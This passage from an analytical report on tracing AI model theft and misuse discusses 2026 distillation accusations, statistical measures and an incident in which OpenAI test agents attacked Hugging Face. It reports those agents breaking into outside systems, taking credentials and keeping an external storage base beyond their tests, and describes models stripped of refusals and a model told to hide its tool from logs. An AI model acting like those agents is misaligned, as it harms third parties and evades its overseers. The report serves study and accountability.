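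Anthropic argues that the original model's safeguards are unlikely to carry over to the copy. This is plausible, because the copier chooses which answers to use and has little reason to include refusals. But the copier can add new safeguards, so a distilled model is not necessarily unsafe.

### What the developer can see

Stealing a weight file may leave a single read in the logs. Distilling a model requires thousands or millions of requests, and the developer can record the account name, payment method, internet address, time and question text for each one.

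A single request seldom shows that someone is copying a model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt any business might send, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. US agencies have advised developers to also look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

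Distillers can conceal their identity by using resellers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but it says Chinese developers reach the model through services that resell access. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that some intermediaries remove the data that would identify the user. The model's developer can therefore have a complete record of the questions without knowing who asked them.

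### The accusations of 2026

Google reported first, on 12 February. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make its Gemini model reveal its full reasoning. Google inferred this purpose from the breadth of the questions. It said its systems had recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning, so the figure counts attempts, few of which may have succeeded. Google named no company, but said such attempts came from private firms and researchers around the world.

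On the same day, OpenAI sent a memo to a House of Representatives committee on China. According to a Reuters report in The News, OpenAI wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to hide the source of their requests, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically.

Anthropic followed on 23 February with the most detailed figures. It accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

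The White House took up the complaint on 23 April in memorandum NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models. He also acknowledged that the resulting models did not fully match the originals' performance, Asia Times reported. The memorandum named no companies, according to Defense One (2026).

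In June, Anthropic said Alibaba had used thousands of fake accounts, according to Finance.ua's *США обвинили DeepSeek, Alibaba и еще четыре компании в копировании американских ИИ-моделей*. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 model to build Kimi K3.

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and listed the American models each had targeted. Moonshot's list had 18 models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

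Later that month, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. VOA described OpenAI's claim more narrowly, saying that OpenAI linked part of an effort to extract protected reasoning to "people associated with Moonshot". The difference matters for attribution because an employee may act without the company's approval.

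### From an account to a company

Anthropic said it had identified all three companies with high confidence. For DeepSeek, it cited shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and said that data attached to the requests led to specific researchers. For Moonshot, similar data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same behaviour on their own systems.

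If Anthropic describes its records accurately, the evidence is strong, because several kinds of data point to the same companies. But Anthropic published only totals, a summary of its methods and an approximate example of a prompt. An outsider can check when MiniMax released a model, but not whether its staff sent the requests. Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It may have good reasons to withhold the rest from the public, since publishing the exact signals would help distillers avoid them.

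The agencies' advisory carries more official weight than Anthropic's February account but is probably not fully independent of it. According to SecureWorld, the advisory describes the same 24-hour switch by MiniMax and the same trick for extracting reasoning. The agencies may also have had their own intelligence, but someone comparing the two documents could still mistake one company's evidence for two separate confirmations.

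Some of the claims also need more precise dates. According to SecureWorld, the agencies said that DeepSeek's campaign helped train its R1 and V3 models, and listed GPT-5 among the targets. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after DeepSeek released R1, so GPT-5's answers could have helped train only later versions of DeepSeek's models.

Account data cannot show what a customer did with the answers. To connect them to a particular model, a developer might give suspicious accounts distinctive answers and then check whether the accused company's next model reproduces them, much as it would test for a planted fingerprint. Anthropic's post doesn't describe such a test, and neither do SecureWorld's and The Next Web's reports on the advisory.

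The evidence tying the campaigns to the Chinese state is even weaker. The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld noted that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction. A government could know about a practice, or even encourage it, without ordering any particular campaign.

The best outside check came from Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The records described Chinese researchers and companies using American models to produce training data for Chinese ones, and showed Beijing encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for industry. This makes the general accusation more credible, but it does not verify the 24,000 accounts Anthropic reported or tie any of them to a company.

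### What the accused replied

Moonshot employee Randy Xian mocked the claim about Fable 5. He wrote that Fable became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a leading model in 15 days. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quoted experts who said the US officials had shown no evidence.

Xian's dates are a good argument against Moonshot having built the whole model from Fable's answers. They do not rule out a smaller contribution from those answers in the final stage of training, or the use of earlier Claude models. Moonshot separately told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from changes to its architecture, not distillation, according to VOA.

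Most of the companies said little about the September advisory. Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. It said distillation was a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry is right about the technique, and Anthropic and the US agencies agree. But this does not answer the more specific allegation that companies used false accounts and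 hid their identities to get answers they had no permission to use.

### One activity, many totals

The accusers' figures cannot be added together, and each unit has its own weakness:

| Unit | Published figure | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Over 100,000 in one campaign (Google) | The total may include attempts that failed |
| Accounts | About 24,000 (Anthropic) | Distillers replace accounts that the developer bans |
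| Exchanges | Over 16 million (Anthropic) | A short answer counts as much as a long one |
| Tokens | Billions (US agencies) | The total may cover questions as well as answers |
| Campaigns | 3 (Anthropic) | Someone must decide where one campaign ends |
| Companies | 6 (US agencies) | One company may appear under two names |

The number of accounts is an especially poor measure of how much a distiller copied. If Anthropic bans accounts faster and the distiller keeps opening new ones, that number rises even if the number of answers stays the same. The accounts in Anthropic's figures averaged only about 670 exchanges each, so many may have looked like ordinary customers.

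The number of exchanges is a better measure but can still mislead. DeepSeek produced less than 1 percent of the exchanges that Anthropic reported, yet one long piece of reasoning may be more useful for training a student model than hundreds of short replies. The agencies' "billions of tokens" also can't be compared with Anthropic's 16 million exchanges, which would contain 8 billion tokens at 500 tokens each and 80 billion at 5,000.

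The number of campaigns depends on how a campaign is defined. The agencies accused six companies of copying models from four American developers. In SecureWorld's summary, DeepSeek targeted all four developers, Moonshot three, and the other companies two each, which makes 15 pairs of copier and victim. The advisory could therefore describe six campaigns, counted by company, or 15, counted by pair. Company names are a smaller source of confusion. VOA calls the developer of the GLM models Zhipu, while the agencies call it Z.ai.

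The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an incident database that collects news reports of harm involving AI. Its entry for the advisory, *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models*, covers all the companies as one incident. The entry's AI-generated explanation describes the harm as having occurred, although its source is an accusation. If the database also has entries for the earlier accusations by Anthropic and Kratsios, anyone adding up the entries could count some of the same requests twice and still miss most of the campaigns.

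### Whether distillation is theft

Google calls unauthorised distillation a form of intellectual property theft, even though it says the copiers use legitimate access to the service. Kratsios accused Moonshot of "stealing proprietary US technology", and a State Department official called it a heist. They argue that a copier benefits from expensive research without paying for it or asking permission. Using false accounts also makes the conduct look much less like ordinary research.

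Critics answer that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output. Reuters reported that distillation is not illegal, and CyberScoop noted that American AI companies face lawsuits over copyrighted work in their own training data. Those lawsuits may show a double standard, but they do not excuse someone else's fraud.

People disagree partly because they use "distillation" for several different acts. Distilling a model with the owner's permission is lawful and common. Distilling it in violation of the owner's terms of service may be a breach of contract, and opening accounts under false names may be fraud, whether or not a court would call the copied answers stolen property. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent allowed for such distinctions in July when he threatened sanctions against distillation that would "cross the line into IP theft".

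A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April would require the government to assess distillation campaigns and publish the names of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its main export blacklist over distillation.

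Whatever the law decides, a count of stolen weights should list distillation separately. The distiller does not have the original file, so there is no copy to recover or match to a recipient. The developer can also limit further copying by closing accounts, which would not work against someone who had stolen the file.

Counting weight theft and distillation together would also distort the traced share. Suppose that in one year developers discover two thefts of weights and trace neither, and discover 18 distillation campaigns and trace 15 of them to a company. The combined traced share is 15 out of 20, or 75 percent, while the traced share for weight theft is zero.

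## The Hugging Face attack and the search for the model behind it

A developer investigating distillation can start with accounts on its own service, but the victim of a cyberattack starts with damage to its own systems and may not know which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all. Hugging Face was in this position in July 2026, after AI agents broke into part of its network. (An agent is a model set up to carry out a task by running software itself, step by step.) The case did not involve stolen weights, but investigators had to find out which model was used and who was running it, as they would if weights had been stolen.

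### How two companies matched their records

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system had carried out many thousands of actions and that the company did not know which model had powered it. The company thought the attacker might have used a hosted model after bypassing its safeguards, or an open-weight model without restrictions. Neither guess was quite right, because the agents ran on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI was testing for hacking ability with some safeguards switched off.

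OpenAI did not realise this at first. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected its data. Two days later a monitoring tool warned OpenAI's staff about unusual activity on the company's research systems, which they had no reason to connect with Hugging Face. Their search led to an account on an outside storage service where the agents had kept files. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files, and the two companies compared their findings:

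| Record | What OpenAI knew | What Hugging Face knew |
|---|---|---|
| Login credentials | The agents had saved them in the storage account | It had already replaced two of them after the attack |
| Storage account | The agents had used it as an outside base | The same account appeared in its investigation |
| Name of an OpenAI server | The agents had broken into this server | The name appeared in its investigation |

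Coincidence could hardly explain all three matches, although each had another possible explanation. Some of the credentials the agents used were already exposed on the internet, where a different intruder could have found them. The server's name might have meant that OpenAI was another victim. OpenAI could check what its agents had been doing on the dates of the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

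The companies linked the attack to OpenAI's models a week after it ended, although OpenAI had much of the evidence on its systems throughout. Later activity inside OpenAI triggered the 19 July alert, so it would not have gone off if the agents had stopped after the attack. An alert on 27 June had led staff to the same kind of test, but they let the test continue. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Even a developer with detailed logs can miss an attack by its own models until a victim gives it something to search for.

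### What 17,000 logged events could show

Hugging Face's first analysis covered more than 17,000 recorded events. From these, its staff worked out the order of the attack and which credentials the agents had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Security writer Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

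Much of this evidence came from logs that the attacking agents had left on an outside machine. Hugging Face recovered them while stopping the intrusion, then matched them with its own logs. If the agents had deleted theirs, the company would probably have had much less evidence.

Hugging Face could not identify the model from the events, because a command looks the same on the victim's server whichever model wrote it. For example, OpenAI found that an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly sold model, had repeated a technique used earlier by agents running an unreleased research model. Hugging Face could see that the technique was used twice but not that two models were involved, but OpenAI could, because it knew which model it had assigned to each test. OpenAI concluded that the research model had carried out most of the attack.

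OpenAI also revised its description of the research model. On 21 July it called it a pre-release model, and a week later an internal prototype that it had never intended to release. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that dated corrections like these preserve what an organisation knew at each point, so they are not a failure of reporting. However, incident lists compiled in the first week may describe the model wrongly.

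Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, checked part of this account in a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the June alert or the matching of records. The finding that OpenAI's models were responsible is still strong, because the company admitted it against its own interest.

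It is harder to say who misused the models. OpenAI's staff started the tests, but nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the US computer fraud law, and compared the case with the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread across the early internet. One reader replied that prosecutors had proved intent in the Morris case but would find it harder to prove here. Statistics that count a case as solved only when an offender is named would list this attack as unsolved, even though its cause is public.

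### The same attack from private hardware

Suppose instead that a criminal group had run similar agents on its own computers, using an open-weight model. Hugging Face might have had much the same 17,000 events in its records, but no developer would have received an alert or held a second set of records to compare with them. Police might have caught the group by tracing the storage account, any rented machines and the payments for them, and still not have learned which model it used.

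The recovered logs could have offered one clue if they included text that the model wrote. Investigators can download the well-known open-weight models and calculate how likely each one would have been to write that text. To compare models A and B, they would add up over every token

evidence for A over B = sum of ln(A's probability for the token ÷ B's probability for the token)

A large positive total is evidence for A. But the investigators might have to guess what instructions the model had received, and altered versions of the same model could have very similar totals. They might therefore identify only a family of models. They would then learn little about the offender, because anyone could have downloaded one of those models.

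Identifying the model would matter much more if its weights were stolen. For a closed model, investigators would need the developer to compare the text with the model. If the text matched closely but the developer's request logs contained nothing similar, the developer would have reason to suspect that a copy was running elsewhere. This could expose a theft that did not show up in the access logs, but only if the victim saved the text and sent it to the right company.

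### Open-weight models named in attack code

Criminals who build a model into a program usually have to name the model in the code, where investigators can find it. In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, described malware called LameHug that attackers had emailed to Ukrainian government bodies. The program sent requests through Hugging Face to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. CERT-UA linked the campaign, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments associate with Russian military intelligence.

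Knowing which model the attackers used was not enough to identify them. But they used a hosted copy, so the host could have a record of their requests even though the weights were public. Attackers using an open-weight model can avoid leaving such a record only by running it on a machine they control.

A model's name in the code can also lead to a false count. In August 2025 the security firm ESET reported PromptLock, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment) that used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. Researchers at New York University then said it was their own prototype. ESET had identified the model correctly, but the program did not belong in a count of crimes.

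Seized equipment would be better evidence than a model's name, because police could compare the model file on it with published weights. This would also work if an offender had typed questions into a private model and copied out the answers. In that case, the seized machine might be the only place to find the model's name.

### Thousands of altered models

Attackers who want a model without safeguards have many to choose from. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic (Heretic is a tool for removing a model's refusals). CBS News had found more than 8,000 by searching for "abliterated" alone, so the total depends heavily on when and how someone searches.

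Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is less clear whether the ban covers a model that answers everything. In early October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, that its uploader had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". The same uploader still offered other unrestricted models there, including another version of GLM-5.3 that refused 7.5 percent of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and left others.

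Some of these models could be useful to attackers. Anthropic reported in September that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after its restrictions were removed. Anthropic sells competing closed models, so it has an interest in the result. Its tests measured what the model could do and did not look for actual misuse.

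The number of altered models measures availability. One uploader may publish the same model in several sizes and file formats, each counted separately. Download figures can also overcount users, since a program may fetch the same file every time a server starts. They can undercount users too, since one person may download a file and pass copies to an entire gang.

Many users also have lawful reasons. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, claims most of the demand comes from legitimate research. The security expert Alan Woodward thinks that giving these models away creates obvious risks, but accepts that defenders can use them to investigate weaknesses. In July, hosted models refused to analyse the attackers' commands, so Hugging Face's own investigators used GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model, on their own machines.

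Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits of unrestricted models outweigh the risks. Download figures cannot settle her disagreement with Weidmann. Even an exact count of users would leave two factors unknown:

misuses = users × share who misuse the model × misuses per offender

If 10,000 people use a model and 0.1 percent of them misuse it five times each, there are 50 misuses. If 5 percent misuse it 200 times each, there are 100,000.

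### Stolen access to other people's models

An attacker can use a model that somebody else has left open instead of downloading one. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that researchers at SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for running models. Like the number of altered models, this figure measures the opportunity for misuse, not how often misuse occurs.

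Decoy servers record actual attempts, but their totals don't measure the number of crimes either. Symantec's decoy logged more than 127,000 requests but did not run the attackers' tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec did not report how many attackers sent the requests or how many real victims they had. The requests came from tens of thousands of internet addresses, but one attacker can use many. Help Net Security describes a follow-up request that came from a different address a day after the first.

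A few addresses can also produce a very large number of attempts. The security firm GreyNoise logged more than 91,000 attack sessions on decoy AI systems between October 2025 and January 2026. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* reports that two addresses made tens of thousands of attempts in one of the two campaigns GreyNoise found. Those attempts mostly used harmless questions to find out which models were available.

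Investigators have learned more about one group that resells stolen access. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes how Pillar Security, another security firm, followed 35,000 attack sessions to a marketplace that sold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40 to 60 percent below the normal price. Pillar traced the marketplace to someone using the name "Hecker", partly because that name appeared on the control panel. The site also had technical records in common with a business that others had publicly accused of attacking its competitors. An alias can help investigators connect cases, but they still need other evidence to identify the person.

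Stolen access also makes account records misleading. If an attacker uses a company's stolen key, the developer's log names that company as the user. If the attacker takes over a private server, any log belongs to the server's owner, who may not know what happened. Zenity Labs, also a security firm, recorded three operators taking over exposed model servers between March and May. One told the model not to reveal the name of his attack tool in any log. If researchers counted every case traced to an account as solved, they would sometimes blame the victim.

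### Why developers' threat reports favour hosted models

Several AI developers publish reports on the misuse they detect. In these reports, they usually trace activity to accounts and sometimes to a group, but seldom to a named person. In November 2025, Anthropic said with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. It gave the group a label but named no individuals. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. A network may include many accounts and several people, so the size of each network matters as much as the number of them.

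Outsiders occasionally obtain similar records. OpenAnalysis examined logs of an attacker who used Claude and OpenAI's Codex programming agent while claiming to do authorised security testing, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft*. This case also involved hosted models.

Developers can investigate attacks that use hosted models far more easily than attacks that use models on private machines, because they control the hosted service and its logs. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks of each kind in a year. Developers detect 10 percent of the attacks with hosted models, while security firms identify the model in 0.5 percent of the attacks with private ones. Published reports would then describe 100 hosted cases and 5 private ones, so hosted models would account for about 95 percent of the reported cases but only half of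 the attacks.

Criminals may prefer hosted models, which are often more capable and do not require expensive hardware. The reports are not enough to establish this, because nobody knows what share of private misuse investigators detect. Changes in the number of reported cases are hard to interpret for the same reason. If developers ban criminals more quickly, some may move to open-weight models on their own machines, and reported cases could fall while the number of attacks stays the same.

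## Comparing the cases and choosing measures

Guns, explosives, nuclear material and model weights differ in what carries the mark, who keeps the records and how far a trace usually gets:

| Case | What carries the mark | Who keeps records | How somebody notices a loss | What investigators recover | How far tracing usually gets | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crime guns | Each gun | Makers, wholesalers and dealers | The owner misses the gun, or police find it | The gun | First retail buyer | About 80% of guns submitted in 2023 |
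| Arms under the UN indicator | Each weapon | Makers, exporters and state registers | The owner misses the weapon, or police seize it | The weapon | Point of diversion | 42%, averaged over 33 countries |
| Swiss explosives | All of a manufacturer's output for about six months | Manufacturers and shops | A licence holder misses stock, or a bomb explodes | Particles in the debris | Manufacturer and period, with a list of possible buyers | Taggants found in 25% of attacks |
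| Nuclear material | Usually nothing added; its composition serves instead | Plants and governments | A stock check or a border search | Sometimes a sample | Type and age, sometimes a likely plant | None |
| Oscar screeners | Each copy | Film studios | A copy appears online | The copied film | Recipient | None |
| Leaked weights | A download link (LLaMA) or a watermark (Miqu) | The developer | The file appears online | A copy of the file | Model, possibly the recipient | None |
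| Distillation | Usually nothing | The developer, by account | Patterns in the requests | Request logs | Company, according to the accusers | None |
| Misuse of hosted models | Nothing; the account serves instead | The host | The host's monitoring or a victim's report | Request logs | Account, sometimes a group | None |

A mark can identify a recipient only if someone recorded who received the marked item, and Swiss explosives shops did not record which buyer received which taggant code. Even with good records, a trace usually ends at a lawful holder, who may not be the offender. The published rates also leave out every gun and bomb that the authorities never learned of.

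Every exact copy of a marked weight file carries the same mark, so one trace can identify the source of many misuses, whereas tracing a pistol tells police about only that pistol. Suppose four marked copies of the imaginary developer Alder's model leak in a year, and criminals use them to commit 1,000 frauds, 970 of which involve the copy that went to partner 17. If Alder traces only that leak, it has traced 25 percent of the leaks but the source of 97 percent of the frauds.

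Recovery, on the other hand, matters much less for files than for guns, because whoever still has a copy can make more.

### Six measures

A small set of measures could cover theft, misuse and tracing:

| Measure | Formula | Data source | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed thefts and leaks per year | Number of each, listed separately | Developers' investigations and court records | Falls if developers stop looking |
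| Time from theft to discovery | Date of discovery − date of copying | Access logs | Omits thefts that nobody has discovered |
| Time from theft to first known misuse | Date of first misuse linked to the stolen copy − date of copying | Access logs and police files | Omits misuse that nobody has linked to the copy |
| Share of misuses with the model identified | Cases with the model identified ÷ misuse cases counted | Police, security firms and hosts | Favours hosted models |
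| Traced share at each level | Cases traced at that level ÷ counted cases to which the level applies | Marks, custody records (who held which copy) and court files | Depends on which cases people leave out |
| Share of copies with a unique mark | Copies with their own mark ÷ all existing copies | The developer's inventory | Omits copies the developer has forgotten or lost |

A reasonable rule for the yearly count would be to call a loss confirmed when the developer acknowledges it or an outside examiner matches a recovered file to the developer's weights. The count also needs a rule for which year a loss belongs to. Linwei Ding began copying Google's documents in 2022, Google noticed in 2023, prosecutors charged him in 2024 and a jury convicted him in 2026. A similar theft of weights could be counted in any of those four years. The year of copying is the most informative choice, but developers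 would have to revise past totals as they discovered older thefts.

The usual summary of time to discovery is the median, the middle value when all the times are in order. The median can rise because a developer has improved its searches. Suppose Alder has discovered three thefts, after 2, 5 and 10 days, so the median is 5 days. It then searches its old logs and finds two more, after 400 and 700 days. The median doubles to 10 days, and the average rises from about 6 days to 223. A developer could keep its figures low by not searching its old logs. Alder should therefore publish how far back it searched, along with each individual time if there are only a few.

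Time to first known misuse resembles ATF's time to crime for guns. For the LLaMA leak, a rough estimate is nearly four months, measured from the torrent's appearance to an allegation dated 26 June 2023 that people were using LLaMA to build chatbots for violent and illegal sexual fantasies. The AI Incident Database lists the allegation on its page *Individual developers or creators using Meta's LLaMA model*. But earlier misuse may have gone unreported, and the chatbots' makers might have obtained the model from an approved researcher rather than the torrent. The estimate also depends on whether these chatbots count as misuse.

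Measuring the share of misuses in which the model was identified requires a standard of proof for identification. Another entry on the AI Incident Database's *LLaMA* page concerns a Chinese surveillance tool that monitored posts on Western social media. OpenAI reportedly found the tool after someone used OpenAI's technology to debug the tool's code, and believed that it ran on a Llama model. A strict count would exclude this case, because nobody outside the operation appears to have examined the tool's weights. The case also shows that offenders who run an open-weight model privately may still expose themselves by using a hosted model for another task.

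For the traced share, investigators should report all four levels together and list separately the cases to which a level does not apply, such as an open-weight model, which has no leaker to find. An outsider should check a sample of these exclusions because investigators could misuse them, much as police can improve the UN indicator by recording a hard-to-trace gun as unmarked. In the three best-known losses (NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu), the developers identified the model every time, but three cases are too few to show that identification usually succeeds. Even if they were a random sample, a method that works only 37 percent of the time would succeed in all three about once in 20 attempts.

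The share of copies with a unique mark is the easiest measure for developers to manipulate. Suppose Alder marks 1,000 copies on locked-down servers but not the ten research copies that 300 employees can open. It can truthfully report that 99 percent of its copies are marked, although an insider would most likely take one of the unmarked ten. Reporting the share separately for copies that people can read directly would be better.

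Nobody could calculate this share for copies outside the developer's control. Even lawful copies are difficult to count. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use was hard to track.

### Small counts and growing exposure

Confirmed thefts are so rare that most yearly changes in their number will be uninformative. If thefts occurred independently and developers confirmed two in an average year, then with no change in the danger, about one year in seven would have no confirmed thefts and another one in seven would have four or more. If five thefts fell at random across two equally dangerous years, at least four would fall in the same year about 38 percent of the time. A drop from four thefts to one is a 75 percent fall, but it would be almost no evidence of improvement. A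 drop from six to zero would be more persuasive, because six thefts would all fall in the same year only about 3 percent of the time. Publishing the counts for several years, without percentages, would make this uncertainty easier to see.

A count can also rise because there is more to steal. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, therefore recommend estimating *exposure*, the number of opportunities for harm, as well as the harm itself. They tried this on conversations in which Americans sought help from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that conversations with a harmful or inadequate reply rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the total rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with such a reply fell from 60 to 33 percent. These estimates are rough because they apply figures for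 ChatGPT to every chatbot.

For weights, the exposure might be the number of organisations holding a closed model. If two of Alder's 40 partners leaked the model last year and three of 120 did this year, the rate halved from 5 to 2.5 percent even though the number of leaks increased. Mengesha and colleagues also suggest a standard form for the question, which specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. A question about weights might be how many of the organisations that held a complete copy of a leading closed model lost control of one in each calendar year.

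This method suits accidents better than attacks. Mengesha and colleagues note that attackers do not announce themselves and that failed attacks go unreported. When they applied their method to cyberattacks, they concluded that the available data could not show a trend. Weight theft has the same problem. Also, a state that wants one particular model will target whichever holder is easiest to steal from, so the risk does not rise steadily with the number of holders.

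Security ratings such as RAND's five levels do not depend on observed thefts, but they measure a developer's defences rather than its losses. A developer that moved from level 2 to level 3 would presumably lose weights less often, but there are too few confirmed thefts to estimate how much less often.

### Estimating missed thefts by staging them

The dummy-file test described earlier can help estimate how many real thefts a developer missed. If the security team catches 12 of 20 staged thefts, its detection rate is 12 ÷ 20, or 60 percent. Suppose it also detected three real thefts in the same period:

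estimated thefts = thefts detected ÷ detection rate = 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5

On this estimate, the team missed two. But with only 20 tests, the 95 percent confidence range for the detection rate runs from about 36 to 81 percent, which puts the estimated total anywhere from 3.7 to 8.3 thefts. Luck also affects how many of the real thefts the team detects. If its true rate were 36 percent, it would detect three or fewer out of 19 thefts about 5 percent of the time. The team could therefore have missed anywhere from no thefts to more than a dozen.

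The formula works worst when the team has detected no thefts. At a 60 percent detection rate, it gives an estimate of zero thefts, but a team with that rate would miss all of three real thefts 6 percent of the time. Developers of leading closed models have no publicly confirmed thefts, so most of them would be in this position. They could use staged thefts to show how strongly a lack of detections suggests that no thefts occurred, but not to estimate the number of thefts.

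Real thieves may also be harder to catch than the testers. A tester has a few weeks and must avoid damaging the service, whereas a spy can wait a year for a colleague to make a mistake. An intruder might control the machine that writes the logs. If the team detects only 30 percent of real thefts, three detections suggest ten thefts instead of five. But testers who work for the company may know more about its defences than most criminals do, which would make the testers harder to catch.

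A developer can inflate the detection rate by staging clumsy thefts. If it catches 20 out of 20, the formula gives an estimate of zero for the real thefts it missed. Outsiders should choose the theft methods, and the developer should report the results for each one. Even then, 20 tests could not cover all 38 attack routes that RAND identified. RAND also estimated how feasible each route was for different attackers, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. Those estimates could help testers decide which routes to try first.

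### Estimating missed misuse from overlapping lists

Researchers could compare two lists of cases to estimate how often criminals misuse a model after it has left the developer, which staged thefts cannot show. Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. They tag some, release them and see how many of the next catch have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that people have also used it to estimate the number of faults in large computer programs.

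Suppose AI developers list 40 cases of serious misuse in a year. Outside investigators, such as police and security firms, list 30, and 12 cases appear on both lists. The developers therefore found 12 of the outsiders' 30 cases, or 40 percent. If they found 40 percent of all cases, their own 40 cases imply a total of 100:

estimated cases = (developers' cases × outsiders' cases) ÷ cases on both lists = (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

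The two lists contain 58 different cases, so 42 would be missing from both. With numbers this small, chance alone gives a 95 percent range of roughly 65 to 130 cases for the total.

The calculation assumes that a case's presence on one list does not affect its chance of being on the other, and that every case is about equally easy to find. It also assumes that researchers can recognise the same case on both lists. The estimate changes considerably when these assumptions fail, even if the true number remains 100:

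| What happens | Developers' list | Outsiders' list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assumptions hold | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 |
| Outsiders add four cases after reading developers' reports | 40 | 34 | 16 | 85 |
| Researchers fail to match four cases that are on both lists | 40 | 30 | 8 | 150 |
| Developers mostly find hosted misuse and outsiders mostly find private misuse | 40 | 30 | 2 | 600 |

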